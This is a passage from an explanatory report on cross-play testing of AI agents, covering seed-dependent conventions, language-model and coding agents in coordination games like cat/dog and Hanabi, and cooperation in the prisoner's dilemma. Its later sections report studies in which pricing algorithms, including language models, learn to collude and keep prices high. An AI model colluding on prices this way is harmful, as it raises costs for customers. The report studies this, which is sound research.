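Agreement between seeds is therefore essential if agents from separate runs must work together. If each agent will work only with people, poor agreement warns that the agents may have learned arbitrary habits, and the company should find out whether its chosen agent's habits suit those people. It should check this even when agreement is good, because Method A and a method whose runs all drive on the right would get the same perfect cross-seed score. Only a test with local drivers, or realistic imitations of them, could tell the two methods apart.

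## When language models supply the policy

A car that learns from scratch in a simulator has no preference for the left or the right until a training run gives it one. A language model, by contrast, already has habits learned from human text when it starts a new game. It can also play from a written description of the rules, without any training on the game, so there is no training seed to vary.

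### What takes the place of a seed

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested two ways of using a language model as a player. A text agent receives the rules, its role and what it has observed, and replies with its next action. A code agent receives only the rules and writes a program that can play both roles. The model's weights stay fixed in both cases, so the researchers treat one generation (a complete response to the prompt) as the counterpart of a training run.

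Most of the cross-play test also applies to code agents. An engineer asks the same model for several programs in separate sessions and treats each program as a training run. Hayler and colleagues took six programs from each model and split them into three separate pairs, as Forkel and colleagues recommend for training runs. They also paired programs written by different models.

Text agents fit the test less well, because Alice's and Bob's moves come from separate calls to the model and nothing has adjusted one to suit the other. Suppose a model follows the code "on means cat" with probability q, both when it signals and when it interprets the light, and otherwise follows the opposite code. Alice and Bob agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so their average score in the cat/dog game is

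10(2q − 1)²

With q = 0.95, this is 8.1. A second model with q = 0.05 would also score 8.1 with a copy of itself, but the two models would average −8.1 together. Copies of one model can therefore coordinate reliably on a code that fails with another model.

Separate sessions are also less independent than separate training runs, because every session uses the same weights, while a new seed gives a reinforcement learning agent new initial weights. Repeated sessions measure how consistently one model responds, but they can't show how a retrained version would respond. Hayler and colleagues generally set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Repeated programs could then differ only because most hosted models don't give exactly repeatable output even at that setting.

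Anyone with the code can reuse an old seed, but a hosted model may become unavailable. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the study's main models, was retired before a late experiment, so the researchers had to use a newer version.

### Nine small games

The code agents used five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the nine games isolates a particular coordination problem. The prompts explained cross-play and told the models to aim for high scores with independently written partners. These are the averages over all five models in six of the games:

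| Game | Self-play | Same model, separate sessions | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat/dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Repeated signalling | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Repeated signalling, scrambled | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

The cat/dog game is the original version, where removing the barrier guarantees 5 points. Repeated signalling is a similar game over ten rounds, in which players can learn a code or take a safe total of 50. In Tiny Hanabi, the first player's move counts towards the score, and the player can also use it to signal which of two cards they hold. In the tunnel, two players lose a point per step until they have swapped ends, and only one at a time can use the narrow part. The researchers based it on a video of two Waymo cars, each waiting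 for the other to go first.

In two of the remaining games, the programs also did poorly in self-play. In one, two players must cross a fragile bridge without standing on it together for too long, and many programs broke the bridge even when paired with themselves. Those failures come from weak policies rather than clashing conventions.

The cat/dog averages hide large differences between models:

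| Model | Self-play | Same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

With only three pairs per model, the middle scores are imprecise; two matches and one clash would give Grok's 3.33. But the two models whose own programs scored highest together scored lowest when paired with other models' programs. Testing Gemini's programs only against each other would have shown no gap.

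Text agents' written reasoning shows how such clashes arise. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on means cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code "natural" because a light that is on resembles a warning, and guessed "dog" without considering bailing out.

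Code agents often relied on alphabetical or numerical order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which pairs the cat with the light being on. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so the cat was paired with off instead.

### When names help and when they hurt

Names can also let independently produced agents agree on a convention, as numbers painted on the levers would in the lever game. Symmetric Tiny Hanabi has two equally good conventions and a safe option worth 8. The code agents scored 9.53 across sessions and across models because nearly all of them matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. Agents trained by methods that ignore names would have to choose the safe option.

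The original Tiny Hanabi has only one best code, which matches A with card 2 and C with card 1. Some programs chose it for its payoff and others chose the alphabetical code, so scores fell when programs were paired with partners from other sessions. In another game, Hayler and colleagues offered one lever worth 1.01 and another marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

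To test whether text agents responded only to the rules and not to the names used, the researchers gave them the same cat/dog situation 100 times, then changed the wording. When the signals became a red light and a blue light instead of on and off, GPT models removed the barrier more often, but two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to bail out. Alphabetical codes are especially fragile under translation because the order can reverse, as it does in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

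A third change was to tell the model that its partner was an identical copy of itself. The share of games in which GPT-5.2 removed the barrier as Alice then fell from about 75% to about 5%. It also nearly always switched the light on, whichever pet it saw, so the light carried no information. If the model had a stable idea of the natural code, this change should have helped.

The scrambled version of repeated signalling gives the best indication of how much copies of a model gain from shared habits. Alice presses one of two buttons, and Bob sees a shape determined by a random link that stays fixed for the whole game. Alice never sees the shape, so the players can't rely on the order of the shapes' names. Programs from the same model scored 51 points more together than programs from different models in the ordinary version, but the difference was under 4 points in the scrambled version. Standard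 errors of 6 to 14 points make the exact sizes uncertain, but the pattern is what one would expect if copies agree mostly through shared habits about names.

### Shared written principles

Developers could still agree on general advice even if they can't agree on a code for every future game. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles and added them to the prompts. The principles rule out any signal that has an equivalent alternative, and any assignment of roles that the players could swap. This resembles other-play, except that the model has to recognise the symmetry from the text.

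The principles worked very well in the cat/dog game. Four text agents from different developers scored exactly 5 in all 16 pairings, though each pairing played only five games. Worked examples from three other games did not have this effect. Code agents' average score with different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, while their self-play score fell from 9.75 to 5.50 because most programs now removed the barrier.

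The advice was too cautious elsewhere. In repeated signalling, GPT-5.2 text agents averaged 82.7 points without the principles but 50 with them, because they took the safe option every round and gave up the chance to settle on a code during play. In symmetric Tiny Hanabi, code agents given the principles abandoned some useful alphabetical agreements, and the same-model score fell from 9.53 to 7.47.

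The researchers then had a language model propose and revise the advice, keeping versions that raised cross-play scores in two training games. The final advice, a single sentence, was to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent and brought modest gains between different models, but it didn't improve agreement between sessions of models other than Grok.

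### More reasoning, mixed results

Longer reasoning makes some models more likely to identify their code as arbitrary. As Alice, Claude Opus 5 never removed the barrier at low reasoning effort but did so in 74% of trials at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5 mini's average cat/dog score instead fell from 3.23 to 0.86, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume a convention that its partner would share.

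Newer and larger models are not reliably better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models by having ten copies of each work together. General ability, measured by users' ratings of chatbots, explained only 2.5% of the variation in how much the groups got done. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and all eight date from 2025.

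### Programs that models test and revise

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported much more favourable results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, published on 30 November 2026. They gave language models ordinary programming tools and up to two hours for each policy. The model writes a program, runs it in self-play, reads the results and revises it, without access to the simulator's source code or the internet. The final program plays without calling the model.

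The researchers ran each model six times instead of using six seeds. Each run started in a fresh session without access to the other runs' work, and the researchers reworded the instructions each time so that agreement between runs couldn't result from identical prompts. The only official feedback was the self-play score, but the researchers instructed the model to aim for high scores with independently written partners and to avoid private conventions.

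The table compares the two strongest models with the best cross-play score that any reinforcement learning method achieved in the paper's comparison:

| Task | Best earlier method: cross-play | GPT-6 Astra: self-play | Cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yōkai, 9 cards, memory aid | 4.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Yōkai, 9 cards, no aid | 0.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
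| Yōkai, 16 cards, memory aid | 0.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 198 | 191 | 200 | 196 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 138 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 7 | 161 | 155 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 23 | 214 | 177 | 231 | 218 |
| Hanabi, two players | 24.4 | 19.7 | 19.4 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

Without the memory aid, both models also beat the 5.7 points that pairs of people averaged in Yōkai, though the human average comes from only 25 games. Among the paper's four main models, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap between self-play and cross-run scores in the OvercookedV2 kitchens, with 209 in self-play and 120 across runs in the wide Test-Time kitchen. Weaker models could do much worse. In the simple Test-Time kitchen, GPT-5.5 scored 127 in self-play and 33 across runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54 and 8.

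The programs for the Test-Time kitchens show how agents can agree without starting from the same code. In one program by GPT-6 Astra, the cook who knows the recipe puts down a marker and watches which ingredient the partner adds. The cook remembers which markers worked and drops those that didn't. The partner's half of the program also adjusts, treating a changed marker during cooking as a correction. A cook written by Claude Fable 5.1 tracks 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals and updates them after each delivery.

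### Hanabi and outside partners

Hanabi is the exception to these results. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest self-play score of the coding agents, 21.9, but its score fell to 18.7 when programs from different runs were paired. Chirra and colleagues suspect that a hand-written program struggles to track all that can be inferred about hidden cards over a long game, whereas a neural network with memory learns to do this over billions of steps.

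The ranking changes with outside partners. The researchers used the human-imitating programs of Dizdarević and colleagues and a separate bot that follows the H-group conventions, a written set that many online players use:

| Agent | Across runs | With human-imitating programs | With the convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, weak entropy bonus | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| IPPO, strong entropy bonus | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
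| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Raising IPPO's entropy bonus improved its cross-seed score by almost nine points, but its score with either kind of outside partner rose by no more than half a point. This is a clear case of agreement between seeds that doesn't extend to people's conventions.

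The last row combines the two approaches. A neural network learns by self-play with a strong entropy bonus, and a second term rewards it for choosing the same actions as a program that follows the written conventions:

loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss

The imitation loss is the average of −log π(a), where a is the program's action and π(a) is the probability the network gives it. Imitating the program steers the network towards conventions that people use, and the network learns to play well through self-play.

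### Why the two studies disagree

Chirra and colleagues point to better models and to repeated testing. To separate the two effects, they compared programs that three models wrote in a single response with the same models' finished programs on ten tasks. Revision raised the cross-play score in 25 of the 30 comparisons, including from 5.7 to 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra in nine-card Yōkai with the memory aid.

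The programs GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single response, before any revision, already beat the best reinforcement learning method in nine of the ten tasks. Their cross-play scores were at most 8 points below their self-play scores in the kitchens and at most 0.4 points below in the card games. Because the programs were already compatible across runs, revision mainly made them more skilful. In the wide Test-Time kitchen, revision raised the self-play score from 190 to 214 but lowered the cross-play score from 185 to 177, as one might expect when the only feedback comes from self-play.

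The choice of games also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both studies, nearly always gambled on the light as a text agent in the cat/dog game, yet its Yōkai programs scored 4.9 in self-play and 4.7 across runs. In longer games, players can often watch their partner and adjust, which they can't do in a single round of cat/dog. Chirra and colleagues didn't rerun the nine small games, so their results don't show that revision would stop a model from gambling there.

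### Do the runs agree because they share a past?

All six runs of a model start from the same pretraining, the first stage in which it learns from text. The runs might agree because the model has read about the benchmark, or because it tends to make the same choices. Chirra and colleagues made three checks relevant to these explanations.

Chirra and colleagues first paired programs from different models, much as Wolski and colleagues varied the implementation of a reinforcement learning method. In every OvercookedV2 and Yōkai setting they tested, these pairs scored higher than the best earlier method did across seeds. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which come from different companies, generally made the best pair. The cat/dog results show that this kind of check can expose a habit specific to one model. It would miss any habit that all the models share, and they were probably trained on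 much of the same text.

Two further tests used newly designed kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, whose solutions no model could have memorised. In Block Grid, GPT-6 Astra scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play, where agents from different runs are paired, while IPPO scored 90 and 31. In Pipeline Cook, GPT-6 Astra scored 81 in self-play and 77 in cross-play, while IPPO scored 80 and 36. The coding agents' advantage in cross-play therefore doesn't depend on having seen the layouts, although they may still have known the rules of Overcooked.

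Finally, the researchers tested the models' knowledge of the games. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens in the benchmark or describe their coordination problems. The two Claude models they asked named all six, but no model could reproduce a layout exactly. GPT-6 Astra played about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, so this knowledge can't explain much of the difference between models. A model may still use training data that it can't recall on request. In Hanabi, the models showed clear knowledge of the human conventions, earning 83% to 89% of the points on questions about them.

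The checks make memorised solutions an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out shared habits from pretraining. When Chirra and colleagues told the same models to maximise only self-play scores, the stronger models wrote programs with larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. The pretraining hadn't changed, so it can't be enough by itself to make runs agree. The instruction to suit unknown partners must also matter, though a model may follow it by choosing whatever seems most obvious to models like itself.

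Studies of conversation need a similar control. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of GPT-5 agents took turns describing images to each other. The researchers compared these pairs with artificial pairs made up of agents from different conversations. The agents sounded as if they had built up a common vocabulary with their partners, but the similarities in wording were not specific to the partner. For game-playing programs, an engineer could give each session its own random names for actions and objects, as in the scrambled signalling game, and see whether the programs still agree.

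Agents can rely on a shared past if their future partners have it too, just as people rely on common knowledge when they work with strangers. Problems arise when a partner's background is different. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of language models settled on stable descriptions over repeated rounds, as pairs of people did, but mixed pairs of a person and a model did not. Mixed pairs remained less accurate than pairs of people even when the prompt was changed to make the models write more like people.

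A model can also score lower with a different model because its partner is less skilled. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Hanabi, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, which looks more like a difference in skill than the result of conflicting conventions.

### Language models that train together

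Seed-dependent conventions arise when agents adjust to each other over many updates, which fixed models do not do. Developers can also train language models together by reinforcement learning, which could bring this process back. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) notes that such training assumes a fixed team, and identifies cooperation with partners outside that team as the more pressing opportunity.

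The nearest experiment is by Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. They consider tasks where everyone shares a reward but each agent pays for its own effort, so one agent can learn to leave the work to its partner. An agent like that does well in training and fails with a partner who also expects help. Their remedy is to train each agent for a somewhat worse partner than it has. If x is the agent's own strategy and y its partner's, the agent maximises

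minimum over p of [U(x, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, y)]

where U is the agent's average reward minus its costs, p is an imagined partner, and KL measures how far p departs from y. A larger τ makes departures cheaper, so the agent prepares for worse partners. An agent that does little work itself has the most to lose if its partner stops, which gives it a reason to contribute.

Qu and colleagues tried this on language models that learned to solve mathematics problems through debate, then paired models from different teams. Their method made collaboration with new partners more reliable, but they describe the experiment as small and preliminary. They also trained each base model only once, so the teams differed in base model rather than seed, and the results can't separate the effect of chance in training from differences between the models.

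*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) compared training a whole team with training one player beside frozen teammates. Both methods reached a win rate of about 80% on the training games. On new games, the win rate was 54% with one player trained and 47% with the whole team trained. This fits the idea that agents can adapt too closely to one another, but the test changed the games rather than the partners, and new games also demand other skills.

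A direct test would train several teams from one base model with different seeds, then exchange their members. Every team would start from the same weights, like the driving agents that all began by imitating people, so the seed would control only the order of the training tasks and the sampling of the models' responses. A small performance gap between the original and mixed teams might reflect this shared starting point rather than the training method. Repeating the experiment from a second base model would help distinguish these explanations.

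## Cooperation between agents with conflicting interests

Most of the agents described so far shared every reward, but some agents have separate rewards, such as two programs that set prices for rival shops. For them, cooperation often means passing up an immediate gain because the other agent would punish them for taking it. Agents that learn this together also learn which actions to punish and for how long, and both can vary with the training seed.

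### Two ways to forgive

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores higher by defecting in a single round, but players who meet repeatedly can punish each other for defecting.

Imagine that two training runs produce these rules, and that everyone starts by cooperating:

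- **Run A:** cooperate if both players made the same choice in the last round. Otherwise, defect.
- **Run B:** cooperate if both players made the same choice in each of the last two rounds. Otherwise, defect.

Run A's rule is known as win-stay-lose-shift, or Pavlov. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that agents trained by self-play can learn it if their initial estimates of future rewards are optimistic enough. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) finds that learners that remember one round can also settle on permanent punishment or on always defecting.

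Both runs' rules deter defection. Defecting once against a partner from run A gains 1 point and then costs 2, because both players defect in the next round. With run B the punishment lasts two rounds and costs 4. But the rules don't work together after a mistake. Here C means cooperate and D means defect, and the agent from run A comes first in the mixed pair:

| Round | Both from run A | Both from run B | Run A with run B |
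|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one player defects by mistake) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| 3 | C, C | D, D | C, D |
| 4 | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| 5 | C, C | C, C | C, D |
| 6 | C, C | C, C | D, D |

In round 3 of the mixed game, agent A returns to cooperation while agent B is still punishing. Both rules treat this mismatch as a new offence, so the cycle repeats. Agent B now defects in every round and agent A in every other round, so A averages 0.5 points and B averages 2.5.

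Another mistake can restore cooperation, but only in a round when A cooperates. If mistakes are rare and equally likely on every move, the mixed pair leaves cooperation at twice the rate at which it returns. The pair therefore cooperates about a third of the time, and in the long run A earns an average of 1.33 and B earns 2.67. Each would earn almost 3 with its own partner.

Without mistakes, the mixed pair would cooperate forever and a cross-play test would detect no problem, so tests of such agents need to force mistakes or vary the starting situations.

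In practice, agents from separate training runs don't always clash in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained agents with LOLA, a method in which each agent takes account of how its behaviour affects what the other learns. Agents from separate runs all cooperated.

### Why each agent's payoff matters

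When agents share a reward, one number describes how well a pair did. With separate rewards, an average can hide what happened. These three pairings all average 2 points per player:

| Pairing | One agent | The other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A with run B, with rare mistakes | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Always cooperates, with always defects | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Two wary agents that defect for half the game, then cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |

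The top row's score is low because the agents follow incompatible conventions, and the middle row's is low because one agent exploits the other's trust. In the bottom row, both agents sensibly refuse to trust a stranger at first. Making the conventions compatible would help the top pair, but making agents more trusting could leave them open to exploitation by the defector in the middle row.

Researchers should therefore publish one cross-play matrix for each role, along with what each agent earns with its original partner. The defector earns more from its victim than the 3 points it could get by cooperating, whereas agents A and B both do worse when paired. Knowing what an agent could earn without trusting anyone also helps. In this game, always defecting guarantees at least 1 point per round, so sensible caution can't explain agent A's 0.5 during the cycle.

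Researchers can't always tell from payoffs whether two agents constantly defect because they are wary or because their conventions clash. In that case, they can pair each agent with a partner that cooperates until the agent defects. A wary agent should eventually cooperate with this partner.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The best evidence on re-pairing agents with separate rewards comes from economics. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers. In each period, both choose one of 15 prices at the same time. If p₁ and p₂ are the prices, seller 1's share of customers is

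q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁, since each item costs 1 to make. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. At a price of about 1.47, neither seller can gain in a single period by changing price alone. This is the competitive price. The sellers would earn the most together at about 1.92, the monopoly price.

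Each seller learned by Q-learning, with a table of estimated returns for every price it could choose after every pair of previous prices. Success is measured by a collusion index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The trained sellers averaged 0.85, without communicating or being told to collude. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness.

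They also re-paired the trained sellers and let them keep learning without random exploration. The index dropped to about 0.20, and the researchers called coordination "almost completely pair-specific". The index later recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Recovery still took roughly 40,000 periods, which would be more than a year in a real market if sellers changed prices every 15 minutes.

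### Re-pairing with learning switched off

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) ran the test with fixed policies in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They used a similar market with 20 prices and repeated the experiment at eight levels of production cost. They took one seller from each of two runs that differed only in seed, started the new pair at random prices, and measured profits over the next 1,000 periods.

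With their original partners, the sellers had an average index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level. With partners from other runs, average profits fell to about the competitive level, and playing for longer didn't raise them.

In another test, the new rival also had different costs from the original one. The index fell by 72% on average, and most of the remaining gains went to the seller with lower costs, which the average does not show.

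Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 1,024 trained pairs and 2,000 random re-pairings. Re-pairing lowered their index from 0.669 to 0.134. The index fell to 0.138 even for sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so the sellers needed compatible ways of returning to the price as well as agreement on it.

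This index uses prices rather than profits, which matters when the two sellers charge different amounts. If one charges the monopoly price and the other the competitive price, the price index is 0.50 but the profit index is 0.17. By the formula above, the seller charging the monopoly price earns 0.118, about half the competitive profit of 0.223. The other seller earns 0.368, more than the 0.337 it would earn if both charged the monopoly price.

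In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) plotted the two sellers' payoffs separately for a smaller set of policies. Most randomly re-paired sellers earned less than the competitive profit. Sensible caution does not easily explain this, because a seller that charges the competitive price earns at least the competitive profit unless its rival charges less.

A low cross-play score means that agents failed to cooperate with each other. This failure is good for customers and, more generally, may be better for everyone other than the agents.

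### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Eschenbaum and colleagues made collusion persist after re-pairing by giving the programs less information. In a second experiment, each program saw only its own previous price. The index was then almost the same with old and new partners, but it was high only in the markets with higher production costs.

A fixed policy of this kind can't respond to its rival, so it can't depend on the rival's habits, and this made the sellers compatible with unfamiliar rivals. But it also can't punish a price cut, and a rival that learned this could undercut it indefinitely. Sellers that kept learning after re-pairing did worse than sellers with fixed policies.

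Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms. Firms could train their algorithms separately and still end up with high prices if they had all agreed to restrict them in the same way.

### Punishment or habit?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that the sellers had learned to punish. They reproduced the price cut and recovery that Calvano and colleagues had observed, then forced one seller to raise its price instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival then cut its price, much as it would after an undercut.

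When both sellers' policies are fixed, each pair of prices determines the next, and there are only 225 possible price pairs. For 914 of the trained pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so these sellers would have returned to high prices after any disturbance.

This doesn't rule out punishment. Two agents from run A in the prisoner's dilemma also return to cooperation from every starting point and respond to any difference in their choices, yet their rule makes defection unprofitable. The researchers' calculations of the profit from deviating are more informative. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the findings of Calvano and colleagues. But the best plan for exploiting the partner's fixed policy raised a seller's long-run profit by 17.5% on average. The average gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until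 their policies stabilised, as in the original experiment.

The sellers also failed the test with a conditional cooperator. This partner started at a cooperative price and kept it until a seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut it. Wary agents would have had no reason to end an arrangement that was already working. The most likely explanation is that the sellers had learned responses that suited one partner and had learned little about how to respond to another.

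### Choosing a policy for strangers

The sellers in these experiments were equally likely to be chosen for re-pairing, but a firm would probably test its policies and deploy one that did well. Luo and colleagues sorted trained policies by how much they earned with their original partner and with a partner that exploited them as fully as possible. Some did well in both cases, while others colluded successfully but were easy to exploit.

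They then treated the choice of policy and learning speed as a game between the two firms. With equal costs, some pairs of choices that neither firm would gain by changing alone led to a collusion index of 0.5 to 0.7 after 10,000 periods, or about three months of price changes. When one firm had lower costs, collusion mostly disappeared because that firm did better by competing. Re-pairing policies at random may therefore underestimate how well carefully chosen policies would collude.

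*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that methods based on neural networks can learn to collude faster than Q-learning, but only in some runs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language models that valued future profits highly began to collude steadily after 195 rounds on average. A language model paired with a trained Q-learning seller never did so in ten runs of 1,000 rounds, whether or not the Q-learning seller kept learning. The language model tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learning seller didn't respond. The two sellers used different kinds of program, so this failure can't be attributed to the seed.

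### Disagreeing about what is fair

Agents may both want to cooperate and still disagree about how to divide the benefits. In one of Stastny and colleagues' games, two players choose between two options and get nothing unless they match. Matching on one option pays 4 points to the first player and 1 to the second, while matching on the other pays 2 to each, which is more equal but a lower total. LOLA had produced compatible agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this game different training runs led to different options, so agents paired across runs often failed to match.

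The researchers also tested agents that punish defection in a coin-collecting game. A score of 1 is the best possible result by either of two standards of fairness. Two agents that tried to maximise total reward scored 0.82, and two that also tried to limit inequality scored 0.95. When the two agents followed different standards, the score was 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player followed which standard. Some agents mistook their partner's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

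Letting at least one agent switch standards raised the lowest score to 0.69. But a flexible agent tends to end up with whatever division a stubborn partner prefers, so flexibility helps it cooperate but also makes it easier to exploit.

### A purely competitive game

In competitive games, the usual self-play score can completely hide a failure. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents to compete for squares on a 10-by-10 grid. The agents paint the squares they visit and can lock them permanently. Whoever holds more squares after 250 steps wins.

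After 8,000 training games, one of the agents beat a player that moved at random 73.5% of the time. After 12,000, it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training opponent stayed near 50% throughout, because the two agents were changing together. An equilibrium policy in a fair contest like this would at least break even with a random player, so the agents can't have reached an equilibrium for winning the game, although Singh describes them as having reached one.

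Singh then replaced the training opponent with a random player in 20% of games, a much simpler remedy than the partner pools described earlier. Across ten seeds, the average win rate against random players was 77.1%, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. The earlier collapse came from a single run, so the comparison doesn't show how often agents would collapse without the remedy. The new agents had also trained against the same kind of opponent used in the test. Pairing them with skilled agents from other seeds would show whether they had learned to play well against strangers or only to beat random players.
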